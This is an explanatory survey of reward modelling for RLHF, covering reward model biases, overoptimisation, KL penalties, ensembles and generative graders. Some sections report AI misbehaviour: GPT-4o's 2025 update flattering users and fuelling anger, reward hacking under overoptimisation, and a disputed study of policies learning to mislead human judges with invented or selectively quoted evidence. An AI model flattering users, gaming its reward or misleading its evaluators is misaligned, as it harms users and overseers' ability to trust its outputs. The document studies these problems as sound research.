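Researchers can compute a reward model's score for every possible one-token answer to a prompt, though not for every possible text. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten leading reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

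Two reward models from the same developer ranked answers quite differently. The Gemma-based model put variants of "love" and "wonder" near the top, along with "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that strangers have lives as complex as one's own. The Llama-based model put "freedom" first. The Gemma-based model ranked slurs and words for violence lowest, while the lowest-ranked answers from the Llama-based model were mostly fragments of computer code. Both models also ranked words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", among the worst answers. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear in the training data mostly in offensive completions that labellers rejected. If so, the models would have learned to penalise the mention of a group as well as the offence.

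The study also compared the reward models with about 12,500 users of the website EloEverything, who had made 1.8 million choices between pairs drawn from more than 7,000 things, people and ideas. The average rank correlation between a reward model and these users was 0.29, meaning they ordered roughly 65% of pairs the same way. Reward models agreed with each other on roughly 78% of pairs on average. Users ranked the universe first, while the reward models ranked it 320th on average. Users ranked the entry "Black people" around 200th, and the reward models ranked it around 6,600th.

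The site's users are volunteers who see pictures and answer a slightly different question, so their disagreement with the reward models is unsurprising. The reward models also disagreed with each other, and one ranked "Sports bra" as the greatest thing of all. This disagreement is more surprising, because developers had trained the models for much the same purpose and all ten ranked well on RewardBench.

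The reward models also tended to score common words higher than rare ones, partly because pleasant words are more common. After controlling for how positive each word was, the effect remained in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" prompt and in eight for the prompt about the worst thing ever. Comparisons are supposed to teach a reward model which answers are better, while a model mostly learns how often words occur in pretraining.

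### Values inherited from pretraining

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" was systematic. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", and with communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Reward models scored these words as answers to 54 versions of the "greatest thing" and "worst thing" questions. Models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. The ten best answers included on average five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models. The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standard.

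The underlying language models showed the same contrast before any training on comparisons. The team paired each of several Llama 3 models with each of several Gemma 2 models on the "greatest thing" question. In all 21 pairings, the Llama model favoured "Freedom" over "Love" relative to the Gemma model.

The team then trained its own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first few thousand steps and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Bringing them close together took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. A developer who chooses a base model for its accuracy therefore also chooses some of its values. The team didn't train policies on these reward models, so the experiments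 don't show how far the difference carries over.

The starting model's knowledge is also what lets a reward model judge unfamiliar text, which creates a tension. The new linear layer starts with random weights, and its early errors can damage useful hidden states beneath it. Yang and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024). They keep the original next-token layer next to the new one and train both on the same hidden states, with a loss of the form

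(1 − α) · Bradley-Terry loss + α · text-generation loss

The second term preserves the network's ability to write good completions while it learns to score them, and Yang and colleagues reported higher accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. But the method may also preserve the base model's biases. The "love" and "freedom" reward models in the one-token study were trained this way. Christian, Thompson and colleagues found a large gap between the Llama and Gemma versions even after training on more than 630,000 comparisons, though they note that they didn't isolate the effect of the second term.

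### Rewards hidden in the policy's own probabilities

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π* = π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every completion to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry loss subtracts one completion's score from another's. DPO puts the first term into that loss and trains the policy directly. Any policy trained this way contains an implicit reward model that gives a completion a high score if training has made it more probable.

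Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared this with the explicit kind, which reads a score from the last hidden state. They trained both kinds from the same six language models on the same comparisons with the same loss. Average accuracy, in percent, was:

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
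| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different style | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward models did worse than the explicit ones when the wording changed, and as well or better when the subject changed. In a smaller experiment on wording, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The team wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and labelled those that agreed as better. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had taught the implicit models to reverse the ranking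 of the paraphrases.

The reason lies in what one training step changes. If the network beneath the final layer stays fixed, a comparison changes the explicit score of some new completion in proportion to

⟨h_new, h_chosen − h_rejected⟩

where each h is a hidden state for a prompt and completion. A paraphrase of the chosen completion usually has a similar hidden state, so its score rises too. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, which compete with each other. Making "discovered" more likely after "Phobos and Deimos were" makes "found" less likely in the same place, so a paraphrase that uses "found" can lose reward even though it means the same. By the same mechanism, a paraphrase of a rejected completion can gain reward.

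Razin and colleagues found evidence against another explanation, that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers before it can recognise them because it is also a policy. They used a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check, finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward models recognised valid routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit ones, but couldn't produce any valid routes themselves.

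Explicit reward models aren't always better. Liu, Yao and colleagues found that DPO models did better than their conventional counterparts on RM-Bench, which may be related to the advantage on unfamiliar subjects. But in reinforcement learning, new wordings are a more common challenge than new subjects, because developers usually choose the training prompts in advance but can't control how the policy phrases its answers.

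### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the trained policy

Developers use benchmarks to choose a reward model, so a benchmark score should predict how good the resulting policy will be. RewardBench, the first such benchmark, soon stopped predicting this. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

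Malik and colleagues checked their successor benchmark, RewardBench 2, against two uses of a reward model. The simpler is best-of-N sampling, in which a fixed language model writes N completions and the reward model picks one. They had 113 reward models each pick from 16 completions per prompt, on seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge, instruction-following and chat. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

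Reinforcement learning is the more demanding use. Researchers used PPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, Tülu 3, with each of 17 reward models. The policy started with an average score of 54.1 across nine tests, and a version trained with DPO reached 60.3. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 brought the policy to about the same level as DPO, and a higher benchmark score within that range made almost no difference.

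Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse in PPO training. They had started from a different version of Llama than the policy, or had learned from different prompts than PPO used. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model and prompts instead of downloading the finished reward model. Best-of-N exposes this problem less readily because the completions always come from the same unchanged policy.

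Shang and colleagues tried to improve the prediction by changing how accuracy counts errors. Since their theory treats most errors on below-average completions as harmless, their harm-aware accuracy counts a comparison as correct if

score of the inferior completion < the larger of (score of the better completion, policy's average score)

In the Mars example, the average score was 0.3. Suppose another reward model with the same average gives "I don't know" −0.5 and the confidently wrong completion −0.4. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training would make both completions less likely. If the confidently wrong completion scored 0.5 instead, both measures would count an error. Estimating the average requires samples from the policy, so the same reward model can have a different harm-aware accuracy for each policy.

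The team tested harm-aware accuracy by training four small language models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on 13 reward models each. They used another reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true quality better than ordinary accuracy did, and using it to choose a reward model usually sacrificed less of the possible gain. A variant that also gave less weight to completions the policy was unlikely to generate did not consistently help. The same pattern appeared with other prompts, with a different stand-in for true quality and with a GPT model as the judge.

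Even so, the correlation stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. With only 13 reward models, chance often produces correlations of around 0.3 in either direction, so the estimates of both the improvement and the remaining weakness are imprecise. Accuracy can rule out a very poor reward model, but a developer choosing among decent ones still has to train a policy on each and compare the results.

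## What happens when a reward model is optimised too hard, and what helps

A reward model that chooses well among a few completions can still degrade a policy trained on its scores for a long time. Typically the score keeps rising, while true quality rises at first, then levels off and sometimes falls. This is called overoptimisation, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

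### Why high scores select for errors

A reward model's score is the completion's true quality plus an error. A completion can score highly because it is good or because its error is large and positive, and choosing the highest score favours both. Best-of-N sampling is the simplest example, since it doesn't change the policy. Suppose the true quality of the completions to a prompt follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. Error then accounts for half the variance in the scores and, on average, half of any high score. The highest-scoring of 100 completions has, on average, a score of 3.5 and a true quality of 1.8.

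With errors like these, it still pays to sample more completions. True quality keeps rising, only half as fast as the score. A fall requires a different kind of error. Suppose one completion in 1,000 is a worthless string with a true quality of −2, and the reward model gives it a score of 10. The reward model will choose that string whenever it turns up:

| Completions to choose from | Score, ordinary errors only | True quality, ordinary errors only | Score, with the worthless string | True quality, with the worthless string |
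|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.0 | −0.4 |

The string appears at least once in 1% of sets of ten completions and in 63% of sets of 1,000. With 1,000 completions, the one with the highest reward-model score is on average worse than one picked at random. Monitoring the score doesn't reveal the problem, because the score rises fastest just when true quality collapses. Reinforcement learning can reach the same point with far fewer samples, because each update makes overrated completions more common in the next batch.

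### The 2022 experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens in language models. Using human judgments to track true quality throughout many training runs would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model in place of people. They used it to choose the better completion in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those choices. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small reward model, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

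They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. If R is the gold score and the starting policy has a score of 0, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends downwards. Both depend on the reward model. The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling is log N − (N − 1)/N, so its square root, d, is 1.9 for 100 completions and 2.4 for 1,000. With best-of-N sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

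The team found these formulas by trial and error, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be right close to the start, where its slope is infinite. But the team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 completions, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

In reinforcement learning, the gold score peaked later and higher with larger reward models, because β fell steadily as the number of parameters grew while α stayed about the same. More comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but training four times on the same ones brought none.

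A policy with 6 billion parameters had less to gain than a smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The optimisation method mattered more than the policy's size. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N sampling did for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

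Gao and colleagues attribute α and β mainly to different errors. Ordinary noise, like that in the first half of the table above, makes the gold score rise more slowly than the learned score, which lowers α. This noise can't make the gold score fall, so they attribute the fall, and most of β, to completions unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

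The gold model's scores are correct by definition, so the setup leaves out the errors people make when they are tired or mistaken about what they prefer. The policies were also too weak to manipulate their scorer deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that the formulas might not hold for policies that can.

### How much optimisation the data can support

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the curves to DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged quality, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Dropping the separate reward model therefore doesn't avoid overoptimisation, and correcting for length didn't prevent it either.

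Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses and carries no information about any others. If only a fraction p of all responses are relevant to a given prompt, about 2pM of the compared responses can be of use. The best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, which leads to the bound

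gain in true quality ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The bound holds however cleverly anyone fits the reward model. While K is the smaller of the two terms, the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence, as in the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the bound and only adds opportunities to exploit errors.

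The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons adds about 0.69 to the logarithm, and doubling N in best-of-N sampling adds about 0.69 to the KL divergence. So a developer with twice as many comparisons can choose among roughly twice as many completions without exceeding the KL budget.

The team tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the peak gold score when it was used to choose among up to 8,192 completions. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, and a curve in √M explained 80.3%. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth, although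 the tests with the larger reward models favoured it. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human judgments or by training a policy. The lack of a training test is the bigger gap, because reinforcement learning increases KL divergence much faster than best-of-N sampling does.

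### Why more of the old data may not be enough

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons may not prevent over-optimisation if all the completions compared come from the starting policy. The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's weights reproduces people's preferences exactly. Training then finds the weights that best fit those preferences on the starting policy's completions. Once the policy has changed, different weights would usually fit better.

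Suppose the true quality of an explanation depends only on its length L, in hundreds of words, and equals 4L − L², so quality rises up to 200 words and then falls. Suppose also that the reward model can only represent straight lines, and that the starting policy writes about 100 words. The best line for those explanations is roughly 1 + 2L, which correctly scores slightly longer ones higher. But it gives a 400-word explanation a score of 9, when the true quality is 0. More comparisons of 100-word explanations would not correct this error, because they would only make the estimate of the same straight line more precise.

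A real reward model can represent far more than straight lines, so fitting it to the data requires fewer compromises, and a larger model requires fewer still. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models are more robust. If a reward model could represent people's preferences perfectly, unlimited data would be enough to learn them, because the starting policy gives every completion some probability, however small. In practice, both the model's capacity and the data are limited.

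### GPT-4o's flattery and the goblins

Developers seldom explain publicly what went wrong in training, but OpenAI has done so twice. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something is wrong, but users also tend to approve of agreement. The new reward and several other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

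The checks before release didn't help because they had the same flaw. The model did well on standard tests, but none measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, as expected, since the model had learned to please users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the test and user trial results were good.

The second case began more harmlessly, when use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) confirms that the cause was a reward for playful, nerdy writing, which OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets, that reward tended to score completions containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than completions to the same tasks without those words. The Nerdy personality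 produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere.

The developers had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also became more common without it, at nearly the same relative rate. Some of the model's completions then went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against goblins to the prompt for its coding tool, Codex.

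Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, investigated why some habits spread like this. They fine-tuned small models to mention goblins or show one of three other behaviours under 15 different system prompts. A habit spread further when the model's hidden states under the training prompt were close to those with no system prompt. They also tried a KL penalty that preserves the model's behaviour under a reference prompt. In reinforcement learning with a faulty reward, the penalty cut the share of completions that exploited the fault from 42–55% to at most 0.2%, and the model's accuracy still improved.

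OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward and GPT-4o's thumbs reward came from single-number reward models or other kinds of scorer. Its accounts of the two cases also don't include a curve like Gao and colleagues', so it is unclear whether less training on the same rewards would have been enough. They do show that a small preference in one part of the reward can visibly change a product with hundreds of millions of users.

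### Does training teach models to mislead people?

If a reward model shares its labellers' weaknesses, a policy that exploits the reward model may also get better at fooling people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this happens under ordinary training. In their main task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a story, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on general chat preferences and another on people's judgments of such arguments. In a second task, the policy wrote programs, and its reward depended on whether they passed the two simplest unit tests.

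People then judged the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They approved of 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the policy's output after training than before, though its accuracy hardly changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general reward model and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the specialised one. The trained policies invented or selectively quoted evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read.

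The paper became a standard citation for models that learn to deceive without anyone intending it. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model for the story questions received the story during training, so neither could tell a true argument from a merely plausible one. The policy received only the first 482 tokens of stories that average about 5,000, and for 86% to 88% of the questions this excerpt didn't contain enough to determine the answer. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognise it, the policy could learn little except how to sound convincing.

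The critics reran the setting with the general reward model. They supplied the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy then rose with the reward, to more than 70%. When they removed the previously missing text again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original effect therefore seems to depend on details of the model and the prompts as well as on the missing text.

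In a reply published with the critics' findings, the original team said they had left the text out deliberately to imitate real supervision, in which people lack the time to check long documents. That is reasonable to study, but the paper described its method as a standard pipeline and didn't mention the omission. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and had no people judge the results, so the programming result in particular still stands, though there are some doubts about shortened prompts there too. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. On present evidence, a policy can learn to persuade people of wrong answers when its scorer can't check them, but we don't know how often this happens when the scorer can.

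### KL penalties and early stopping

The usual defence is a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without one, then added penalties of various strengths. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, but at any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping in their experiments, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

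Early stopping works if the developer knows when to stop. In the example with the worthless string, choosing among 100 completions gives a true quality of 1.4, close to the best available, but the learned score doesn't show where true quality peaks. Finding the peak requires a separate measure, such as human comparisons of saved versions of the policy, and the release of GPT-4o shows that a separate measure can miss the same flaws as the reward. Even with perfect timing, early stopping can't raise true quality above the peak reachable with that reward model.

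*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error gets larger. The policy can then earn a high average reward with a small KL penalty by very occasionally writing a completion that the reward model vastly overrates and otherwise behaving as before.

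For example, suppose a completion has a score of x, and the reference policy writes it with probability 1/x³. A new policy writes it with probability 10/x, which adds about 10 to the expected reward. If x is 1,000, the new policy writes this completion 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. If x is 1,000,000, it does so once in 100,000 times, and the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. As x grows, the KL penalty approaches zero, but the expected reward stays about 10 points higher and true quality is practically unchanged.

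If the probability is e^(−x) instead, the distribution has a light tail, and the same trick requires a KL divergence of about 10 however large x is. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit if true quality and the errors are independent, both have light tails, and true quality has no upper limit.

The two reward models they tested looked light-tailed, at least on text from a real language model. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that wrote the best one 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. So the catastrophic case seems unlikely for models like these. But the reassuring theorem doesn't quite apply, because real errors are probably not independent of quality. For example, a reward model that overrates length makes larger errors on longer answers, and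 length also affects how good an answer is.

### Bounded rewards

A heavy tail does no harm if scores can't exceed a fixed limit, and Kwa and colleagues name bounded rewards as a remedy. The limit must apply to each completion's score. If a developer applies a bounded function to the average reward, the policy soon gains almost nothing from raising the average further. It then does best by keeping the average high with a few extreme completions and otherwise behaving as it did before training.

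A limit on scores also reduces the effect of less extreme errors. In the example with the worthless string, suppose the developer caps every score at 4 and chooses at random when several completions reach the cap. Among 1,000 completions, the string is then chosen 29% of the time instead of 63%, and the average true quality rises from −0.4 to 1.0. This is still worse than choosing among 100 completions with no cap. At the cap, an excellent completion and an overrated one get the same score. With a lower cap, more completions would tie with the worthless string, so it would be chosen less often, but more of the useful differences between good completions would be lost.

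### Ensembles

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. If the models' errors are independent, averaging the scores cancels much of the error. With four such models and the ordinary errors from the table, 80% of a high average score reflects true quality, compared with 50% with one model, and the best-scoring of 1,000 completions has a true quality of 2.9 instead of 2.3. A more cautious developer can use the lowest of the four scores, so that a completion earns a high reward only if all four models score it highly.

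An ensemble of reward models doesn't help if all of them overrate the same worthless completion. Reward models often share errors because they learn from similar data and start from similar language models. The ten that Christian, Kirk and colleagues studied agreed with each other more often than with human users. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation. In the title of one, Eisenstein and colleagues state that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed to score each completion in training.

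### Fresh comparisons

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons on-policy and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If the policy covers the total distance d in k equal stages, with a newly trained reward model for each, the gold score becomes

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

so the extra stages add β · d · log k. At the peak of an ordinary run the gold score equals β · d. Four stages would add 1.39 times as much again, and more than double the improvement. This is a calculation and not an experimental result. It assumes that α and β are the same in every stage and that the distances simply add up, and it must fail for very large k, since the formula doesn't hold over very short distances. Fresh comparisons also don't remove ordinary noise, which α reflects.

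The main limit is that each stage has to wait for new judgments. If the labellers can't spot an error, or prefer flattery, the new comparisons will reproduce those flaws.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues look for some of the same benefit without new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, but give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight of a comparison is

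π_now(chosen) · π_now(rejected) / ( π_old(chosen) · π_old(rejected) )

If the current policy is twice as likely as the old one to write the chosen completion and three times as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison counts six times. In theory, with enough data, this weighting gives the best reward model for the current policy. In the example of explanation length, it would give more weight to the longest explanations in the data and so flatten the line.

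The team trained each policy in three stages and reweighted the comparisons between them. An 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people. The policies' completions beat the reference answers at these rates, in percent:

| Task and policy | Standard training | With reweighting, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 79.8 |
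| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The improvements are consistent, but reweighting may not explain most of them. The method also moves the reference policy for the KL penalty forward at each stage. In a separate run with the smallest Pythia, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Exact weights vary so much that a few comparisons would dominate training, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. Such small differences in weight seem unlikely to produce all of the remaining gain, and some of it may come from retraining the reward model.

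Reweighting also can't fill gaps in the old data. If no comparison includes a 400-word explanation, no set of weights will teach the reward model that such explanations are bad. The method also requires the probability of each completion under the policy that wrote it, which rules out many public datasets.

### Training on the reward model's own failures

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) fills some of these gaps by searching for completions that the reward model misjudges. Its method, REFORM, starts with a policy that writes the kind of completion people prefer. At each step, it takes the policy's most probable next tokens and picks one that leads to a low score while keeping the text fluent. The result should be a good completion that the reward model underrates. A second policy, trained on reversed preferences, writes bad completions in the same way,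 except that the search picks tokens that lead to high scores.

For the Mars prompt, the first search might produce an unusually worded answer that correctly names Phobos and Deimos but scores below the one about Io and Europa. The second might produce a polished answer about Io and Europa that scores above the correct one. REFORM keeps only the answers that the reward model misranks, adds them to the training data with the right label, and retrains the reward model. It searches for variants of only the 5% of original comparisons that the reward model predicts most confidently, because earlier work found that such examples influence training most.

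Pathmanathan and Huang tested reward models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on two datasets about helpful and harmless answers. They altered the test completions by padding them, capitalising or misspelling harmful words, or repeating harmful phrases. On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy under these changes than ordinary ones, and were about as accurate on unaltered text. Policies trained on their scores wrote completions about as good and varied as before.

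No human checks the search's labels. The method relies on a policy trained on good completions still writing good ones while the search steers it towards low scores. Where that fails, the new training data contain labelling errors. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the completions that the search finds, and don't present the method as a universal solution. The search also finds only the failures that its two policies can reach from existing comparisons, whereas a policy in a long training run may move much further from them. The tests used four kinds of alteration that the researchers chose in advance, so the results don't establish how much longer a policy could train on the corrected reward model before true quality began to fall.

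## Language models that grade in words or against a rubric

A generative grader is a language model that reads instructions, the prompt and one or more completions as text and writes a judgment, which a program converts into a reward. A conventional reward model outputs only a score. If it gives one explanation 1.2 and another 0.4, the developer can't tell whether the second scored lower because of a false claim or because of its length. To change what the model rewards, the developer has to collect new comparisons and retrain it.

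### From a judgment to a number

The most direct way to turn a language model's judgment into a numerical reward is to ask the model for a rating. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rate completions from 1 to 10 in a fixed format, and a program rescaled each rating to between 0 and 1. Such ratings are coarse. The policy wrote 16 completions to each prompt, and there were only ten possible ratings, so some completions always tied.

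The grader's next-token probabilities give a finer-grained score than its written answer. If the instructions ask whether completion A or B is better, the reward for A can be the probability of the token "A". B can be a reference completion, so that every sample for a prompt is compared with the same text. The method also works on a single completion, with a question such as whether the answer is correct.

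These probabilities become less useful if the grader reasons in writing first, because the reasoning usually settles the verdict before the grader writes the verdict token. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a grader that reasons about one completion before labeling its quality. The probability of a positive label was below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases and above 0.9 in 46.0%, leaving only 11.7% in between. Two good completions of different quality would often get almost the same reward.

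Voting can restore some gradation to the reward. A grader that samples its reasoning may reach different verdicts on the same completions, so a developer can run it eight times and use either the share of votes or the majority verdict as the reward. The grader then has to generate eight times as much text.

A developer can also compare the policy's completions in pairs and count each one's wins. Suppose a grader compares all ten pairs of the five Mars completions. The fully correct one wins four comparisons, the hedged one three, the one with the wrong year two, "I don't know" one, and the confidently wrong one none. The average is two wins, so the advantages are +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2. These are evenly spaced, although the reward model in the earlier example scored the first two completions only 0.2 apart and the last two 0.7 apart.

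### Gains and costs

A written judgment lets a developer read the stated reasons a completion lost points and change the criteria by editing the instructions. The grader can also work through a calculation before giving a verdict, whereas a single-number reward model must reach its score in one pass. However, the written reasons may not be the real cause of the verdict, so they offer clues to the grader's errors rather than a full explanation.

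Neither kind of scorer is consistently better on benchmarks. *ReasonGRM* (2025) reports results on RM-Bench, which pairs right and wrong answers in different styles. The accuracy of RM-R1, a generative grader with 32 billion parameters, fell 13 points from the easy pairings to the hard ones, from 89.5% to 76.7%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a single-number model with 8 billion parameters built on Qwen3, fell 22 points. But on the original RewardBench, the generative DeepSeek-GRM scored 86.0%, while an older single-number Skywork model of the same size (27 billion parameters) scored 93.8%. On another benchmark in the same paper, DeepSeek-GRM scored higher, 69.0% to 60.2%.

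### Scores against rankings in training

Wang and colleagues compared a single-number reward model with a generative grader in reinforcement learning. They trained both from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 40,500 human comparisons. The generative grader also learned from the labellers' written reasons, which the single-number model couldn't use, so any difference in results could come from the extra information as well as the format. They then used each scorer to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO in groups of eight completions.

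They tried three ways of turning the generative grader's verdicts into rewards. One was the probability that it preferred a completion to a reference. Another was a ranking within the group, based on all 28 pairings. The third was the number of wins against eight anchors, which are completions that a fixed reference policy wrote before training. The results for policies that reasoned before answering were:

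| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard v2 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 38.8 | – |
| Single-number reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 | 8.2 |
| Generative, verdict probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 | 10.5 |
| Generative, ranking within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 | 13.2 |
| Generative, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 | 10.6 |
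| Generative, wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 | 11.8 |

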